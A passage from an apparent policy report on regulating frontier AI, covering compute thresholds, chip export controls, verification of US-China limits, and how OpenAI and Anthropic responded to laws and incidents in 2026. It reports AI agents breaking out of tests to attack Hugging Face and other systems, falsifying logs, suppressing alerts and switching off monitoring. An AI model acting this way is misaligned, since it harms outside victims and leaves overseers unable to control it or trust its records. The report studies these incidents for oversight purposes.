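Estimates of the real pace of algorithmic progress vary a good deal. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match an old image-recognition result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every eight months, or 2.8 times a year, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about four times a year. At the slowest of these rates, the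 computation needed for a given result would take more than four years to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25, compared with about 15 months at sixfold a year.

The threshold still covers the frontier because the leading companies keep spending more on training, but each year more developers can build a model with any given ability while staying below the threshold. This hardly matters if the main danger comes from whichever system is the most capable in the world, but it matters a great deal if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then after about five and a half years even the eight-chip server could, in a year of running, match what 10^26 operations of training achieve today.

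Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up. Dividing it by three each year would bring it to 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years, and a training run of that size would cost about $5 million on the assumptions above. The rule would then apply to many universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. Testing models for particular abilities would be more precise, but somebody would have to test the models below the threshold too.

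Some developers won't need to train a large model, because they can start from one that another company has published. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. If the lag is still that short, rules for the leading closed models control access to a new ability only briefly, unless the companies that publish open models follow similar rules. Those companies are mostly well known and easy to find, but many of the strongest open models come from China, where an American regulator has no authority.

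### Rich laboratories with little revenue

The state laws apply in full only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and some well-funded laboratories earn almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 before releasing a product. Either company could have paid for several training runs of 10^26 operations.

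Little evidence suggests that developers stay below the revenue line on purpose. Both companies chose their plans before California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and a developer is unlikely to give up $500 million in sales to avoid writing a safety plan. The line still leaves a gap, because a developer below it that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations needs no safety framework. California does require that developer to report critical incidents and publish a report with each new model, but if it releases nothing, it has no model report to publish.

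The FRONTIER Act would only partly close this gap because it keeps a revenue requirement alongside its spending test. It would be better to test only spending on computing power, because a developer can postpone sales but can't train a frontier model without a lot of computing power.

### Systems that stay inside the company

Developers routinely use models before releasing them. OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Keeping a model inside the company for a long time can therefore be a sign of care, but it can also be dangerous, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

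This evidence shows that developers use powerful systems internally and that those systems can harm outsiders, but not that companies delay releases to escape oversight. A rule that applies only at release would give companies some reason to delay, especially if an unreleased system speeds up their own research.

A regulator can infer from power use and chip purchases that a company is training a large system, but not what the finished system is doing inside the building. To learn that, the regulator needs staff who will talk, auditors with access, or reports like the quarterly summaries that California requires from large developers. Because an AI system can falsify logs, an inspector who relies on the company's records could be misled even if everyone at the company is honest. Records of important activity should therefore be kept where the system under test can't change them.

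### Work that moves abroad

The best evidence that AI work moves in response to rules comes from chip controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the chips, but apparently they could lawfully rent time on them in neighbouring countries. Patel described ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

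Some of those data centres would have appeared anyway, because Microsoft and other American companies were also building in the region. But after buying became illegal but renting apparently stayed legal, a good deal of Chinese demand moved within a few years to places where renting was possible.

These companies moved to get chips, not to avoid safety tests, so they are an imperfect guide to what an American developer would do under a licensing law. None of the cases above involves a frontier developer leaving the United States to escape a safety rule. A developer that did leave would have to move its staff or manage them from a distance, and it would still need American chips. It would also gain less than Kaushal and Nolan expected if the law covered models sold in the United States as well as models trained there. The EU act already covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe,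 so a developer that moves to avoid it must give up European customers.

### Megaspeed and the slow reach of the law

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to press reports collected in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, Megaspeed would have bought about 115,000 chips, more than eleven times the number in the 10,000-chip cluster described above. The $4.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's review of trade records, so the purchases were visible in those records.

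American authorities were slow to act on what they knew. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official chronology. The investigation into possible export violations began in 2024. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department later took over what became a criminal investigation.

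The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed and six other companies until 23 November 2026. By then the case had become a public scandal, because US officials suspected that a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive worked for Chinese intelligence. No court has confirmed this. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit was among the other six, called the unit's listing "erroneous".

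Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Either way, about two years passed between when the inquiry opened and the blacklisting, long enough for a developer to train several generations of models.

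The effect of the blacklisting is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, noted that Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to certain foreign-made goods. Since most of Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get them. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the government will now presume against granting Megaspeed any licence. For advanced chips, this second view seems more accurate. Even if a blacklisting stops future purchases, though, a company can still use the equipment it already has.

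Help from other countries could matter more. Malaysia said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. It also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysian officials can inspect a building in Malaysia without the permission that American officials would usually need.

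### The rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that extended controls on chips to cover who uses them as well as where they are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would stop companies from getting round existing limits by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

Suppose a data centre in Brazil wants to rent advanced American chips to a company headquartered in China. Under the rule, anyone who knowingly supplies the chips needs a licence if the data centre will provide that company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed equal here to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, and that suppliers should keep records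 of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before shipping.

The rule can also cover chips already abroad. If the Brazilian data centre installs its chips for local banks and later wants to rent them to the Chinese company, it must first apply to the US government for a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence. Advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now generally need a licence too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for companies with American headquarters, which applies only if the supplier reports the transaction.

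The 750-chip limit is fairly strict today, since 750 of the 2023 chips would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. But like any other compute threshold, it weakens over time. If efficiency triples each year, then in two years those chips could produce the same result in under six months, and in three years they could do it in about two months.

The rule may also be hard to defend in court. BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

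The rule's larger limitation as a safety tool is that it applies according to who owns the customer, not how carefully the customer works. A reckless American laboratory could therefore rent the same chips in Singapore without a licence for remote access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed the export control on the weights of advanced models. A safety regulator could still build on the rule's ownership checks. If data centres must know who owns a large customer, a law could also require them to ask whether that customer has filed a safety plan.

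### What the licensing figures show

A government can also choose not to use the reach it has. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000. BIS gave these approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, after President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip with a 25 per cent fee for the government.

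The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has listed all four companies as linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31 per cent of the approved chips. All the approved chips would be enough for almost 88 clusters of 10,000 chips each.

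However, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none of the approved H200s had arrived by May, and that in July a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, which were trying to develop their own chips. He thought those chips were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As a member of the administration, though, he has reason to play down the risk.

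In the deterrence test, access to American chips is one of the benefits, B, that could persuade a foreign developer to accept conditions. It gives the United States little leverage over a company that doesn't want the chips. Tight controls can weaken this leverage by giving China a stronger reason to build its own supply. With loose controls, foreign developers can buy the chips without agreeing to much in return. Selling chips on condition that the buyer tests its models would at least use the leverage while it lasts, but the United States would need a way to check the tests.

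Congress may tighten the controls. Lau and colleagues report that on 1 December 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. By then Nvidia had begun requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips were.

### What international verification would need

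If the United States and China agreed to limit training, each would have to know where the other's large clusters were. Export records help track American chips sold abroad, but they don't show how many chips a Chinese factory makes for Chinese customers. Each side would have to declare its own stock of chips and let the other check the declaration, for example by comparing it with factory output and power use and by visiting data centres. Finding anything left out would depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

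Counting chips is not enough, because the same cluster can train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Occasional visits would miss many training runs. If inspectors come once every 90 days, the chance that a visit falls during a run of L days is

L / 90,

as long as L is less than 90. A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips lasts 116 days, so inspectors would be certain to arrive during it. On 100,000 chips it lasts 12 days, and the chance falls to 13 per cent. Better algorithms have much the same effect. After two years of threefold improvement, 10,000 chips could produce the same result in 13 days, and a visit would coincide with the run about one time in seven.

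Inspectors would therefore need reliable records of how the chips had been used between visits. The records would have to be hard to falsify and show whether a large training run had taken place without revealing the model or the customers' data, since neither country will open its best laboratories to the other's engineers. The two governments would also need to agree in advance on how to respond to a violation, because otherwise finding one might only lead to a dispute.

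McGinnis's objection that nobody could verify a treaty still applies to a ban on AI research in general. A limit on very large training runs is much easier to verify, because inspectors can look for data centres instead of ideas. But the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, and inspectors would then have to watch more places.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The two governments have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry gave a similar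 account and confirmed plans for a channel for AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

By 11 November Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that a human should always be involved in launching a major military operation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports, citing Fox News, that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. None of these announcements provides for inspections or limits training.

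Even setting up a channel for warnings takes work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and assign technical staff to handle them. He suggested that an autonomous agent breaking into websites in either country would be likely to prompt a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected that it would take a more serious incident, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. McGuire thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

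The United States does not yet meet Triolo's first condition. At the start of December 2026 it had no federal law requiring AI companies to report such incidents, and California's reports go to a state emergency office.

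## What developers did under promises, laws and public pressure

Developers' conduct since 2023 gives some evidence of what they want, which formal models have to assume. A company may take a precaution because of oversight, because its leaders fear the harm, or because the precaution is good for business. These motives often favor the same action, so the most informative cases are those in which one of them was absent or favored the opposite.

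### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who found flaws. The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept these commitments, and they faced no penalty for breaking them.

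In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had kept that part of its promise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

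| Company | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 |
| IBM | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 |
| Apple | 13 |

The average score was 53 per cent. Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which they also do in advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but the company scores they describe fit only the lower figure.

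A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores therefore measure openness as much as conduct. They can also be too generous, because companies that don't make AI-generated images or audio automatically got full marks for labelling such content.

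The study can't show that the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business, in which case commercial interest explains much of the pattern.

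High scores also did not reliably predict later conduct. OpenAI ranked first and earned its points for testing, but about a year and a half later its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Companies had committed to look for dangerous abilities, but the commitments included little about how to contain a model during testing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' own safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, but under some of them a company may weaken or withhold safeguards if its rivals lack similar ones. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the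 rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to contain a similar clause, under which Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company's adoption of its precautions might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The reasoning behind these clauses is fairly good for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, a careful company protects few people by refusing. The reasoning doesn't work for loss of control, because a second escaped system adds danger whatever the first one does.

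These clauses also let the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI has promised 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 3. If OpenAI judged that its other conditions were met, it could lower its safeguards to just above 3. The company makes that judgment itself, while under pressure from the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February, removed that pledge and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Only one company can be ahead of all the others at a time, so if every developer adopted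 this rule, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

Competition best explains that change. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, someone punishes a team that breaks its promise, but a company can rewrite its own policy before breaking it.

Yet in the same week Anthropic kept another promise, with serious consequences for the company. The Department of Defense wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply chain risk, ordered its products out of department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in department work. LawAI, a legal institute, follows the court cases on a page that also includes its commentary on the dispute and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If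 We’re Lucky*. A federal judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

Short-term commercial interest doesn't explain that refusal, and the government was pushing for fewer limits. Refusing may have pleased Anthropic's staff and other customers. It may also have been easier to accept than a long pause, which could leave a company behind its competitors, because the cost of a lost contract is roughly known.

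### California's disclosure law in its first year

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, which makes some of these promises enforceable. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times since then.

The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February. OpenAI's framework appeared to require extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The ambiguity helped OpenAI defend itself, which gives other developers a reason to write their frameworks vaguely.

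The later accusations are about missing risk ratings. In May OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that sorts risks into four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Under this framework, each new model should get a rating from one to three in each area. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, reports the Midas Project found no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the basis of its approach. The Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control separately.

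OpenAI may have made the ratings without publishing them. The state attorney general could demand to see them, but the Midas Project can't. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties can't sue over a breach of the law's reporting duties, so enforcement depends on the attorney general's willingness to act.

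Two outside critics told Fortune (2026) in July that the model behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the Preparedness Framework. One of them, the Midas Project's founder Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the model had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether it had reached that level, and the question remains unresolved. OpenAI later gave the "critical" rating to Astra.

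No fine or court ruling under SB 53 was known at the start of December 2026. The law has produced documents, including frameworks that outsiders can compare with a company's conduct, but nobody can yet tell whether it has made that conduct safer.

### California turns to older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but mainly on grounds other than SB 53. The title page of Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. He also says that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI replied that it takes the problem seriously and that the suit singles it out for something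 every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

California had financial reasons to treat OpenAI leniently. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

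The size of any penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a separate violation, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a court order requiring the company to make its testing safe. The order could matter most, because SB 53 gives the state no say in how a company runs its tests.

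According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. Neither OpenAI's voluntary promises nor SB 53 had given the public a count like this, but the state obtained one within about two months of its first subpoena. This is the clearest sign in the California record that legal pressure made a developer disclose more.

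According to the complaint, OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes a policy OpenAI had published on 16 September, which was to disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain". If Bonta is right, OpenAI was more open about subjects it chose itself than in answering a prosecutor's questions. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

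Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks and reports that several state attorneys general are investigating. A coalition of attorneys general has demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

California may also rewrite SB 53. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition of reportable incidents that would cover the Hugging Face breach. LawAI suggests listing events that anyone can observe, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls, whether or not anybody is hurt. It also suggests covering every model a frontier developer makes, because public information doesn't show whether the main model in the breach was above the 10^26 threshold. The order also raises the possibility of placing licensed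 verifiers inside frontier companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### Reports to the European Union

The European record is even shorter, because the European Commission could not enforce the duty to report serious incidents until August 2026. It had issued no known fines by the start of December.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

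Legal uncertainty could explain the difference. The EU act defines a serious incident as one that causes death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Lawyers usually read "damage to property" as physical damage, and the Hugging Face attack caused none. The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed both extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

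The act may also not cover models that a company never sells. The main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, shortly before the agents got into Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural reason for the report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could more easily have argued that it had nothing to report.

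Publicity explains OpenAI's report to the AI Office at least as well as the law does. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI revealed little by reporting it. The RubyGems incident had not yet been publicly linked to OpenAI in the same way. Two known cases are too few to separate these explanations, but a regulator learns little from its reporting rule if it hears mainly about incidents already in the news.

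### The incidents of 2026

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models reached outside systems. On 30 July the company disclosed that the models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

| Date of incident | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
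| From April | Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests | 30 July |
| May | OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems with packages | After the Hugging Face disclosure |
| June | OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | After the Hugging Face disclosure |
| July | About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
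| Summer | OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | By 25 September |
| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training got round network limits and contacted an outside chatbot | By 25 September |

Reuters notes that companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. In the deterrence test, the chance of detection, p, is much higher for an attack on an outsider than for a skipped safety test, because the victim has a strong reason to report the attack. A company can hide an escape indefinitely if it harms nobody outside.

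Some disclosures came without a complaint from a victim. In early October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. No law clearly required either disclosure, and both were embarrassing. Bonta then cited both in his lawsuit. Citing public evidence is fair, but it gives other companies a reason to publish less. LawAI suggests partial protection for companies that report incidents, as in aviation, where a person who reports a mistake can avoid some penalties.

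Criminal law has not yet been tested in this area. LawAI thinks American prosecutors could try using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. They would have to persuade a court that a company can be responsible for a break-in that its AI agents carried out and no employee intended.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models it meant to deploy. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

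Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. It did this six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so the pledge was not the reason. The company paused only particular activities, whereas the old pledge could have stopped the development of a model altogether.

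By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a second, wider pause, covering "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked this pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but gave no date. A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions.

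No law or official ordered any of this. Members of Congress had introduced two bills before the August pause, but California had not yet opened its formal investigation. The simplest explanation for that pause is fear of another incident. OpenAI had just learned that it couldn't contain its own agents, and it stopped the kind of training in which they act most freely. By late September it also faced subpoenas and a much angrier public, so fear of regulation may have played a larger part by then.

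Commercial interest probably limited how much the companies stopped. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout August, and two weeks is only about a sixth of a three-month lead. The decision on GPT-6.1 cost more because it meant giving up a planned product. But few customers would want an agent that ignores its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious.

### The call to slow down, the evaluators and the Accord

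By September, people inside the industry were asking for more than temporary pauses. Current and former OpenAI employees, quoted in Bonta's complaint, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". An Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

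Amodei asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). WLRN reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less keen and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

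The promises did not extend to steps that could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't take them too. A company can admit evaluators without losing much time, and may gain customers' trust. If it slowed down alone, it could fall behind, and Amodei left that step to coordination. This is roughly what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts for executives who sincerely want a slowdown. But a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would say the same thing, so its statements alone don't show whether it is sincere. A better test will be whether an embedded evaluator publishes something that its host would have preferred to keep quiet.

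The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, commits developers to even less. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness. An auditor could partly correct this weakness, but only if the public sees the findings. The companies had a commercial reason to sign, because a voluntary accord with a president who opposed binding rules might make a stricter law less likely.

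AI companies now face legal pressure from opposite sides. Consumers accuse them of agreeing to slow down, while the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits reportedly sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to stop further development, arguing that the companies can't control what they build. The report of that lawsuit needs confirmation because it comes from Sostav, a Russian trade site, which was relaying an American site in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

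Congress has also become more interested since the November elections. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of serious AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose incidents.

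### Did rivals slow when OpenAI paused?

Other companies kept releasing models. Around the time of OpenAI's August pause, Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026), and Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 two days later (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), two days after the incident that preceded OpenAI's second pause. On 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

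These dates rule out the most hopeful possibility, that OpenAI's rivals would immediately hold back whatever they had ready. They provide almost no evidence about whether rivals slowed their research, because a company finishes most of a model's training well before releasing it. If a rival cut back its training in August 2026 and then took eight months to prepare its next model for release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, the gap in its releases would appear around April 2027.

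There were a few signs of restraint. Google limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and Zuckerberg, while arguing that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But neither company needed OpenAI's example to act as it did, because every laboratory had seen the same attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also had its own break-ins to deal with. If several companies become careful after the same shock, they will pause at the same time even if none of them is responding to the others.

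No one outside the companies knows what they would have done without the promises, laws and public pressure. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but it may have planned that date anyway, brought it forward because OpenAI was in trouble, or delayed it for more tests. To find out, researchers would need the companies' release plans from before 11 July and records of how much computing power they devoted to training each week. Auditors with access to unreleased systems could collect both, but publishing them would let rivals learn a good deal about each other's progress.

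## What funding conditions have achieved

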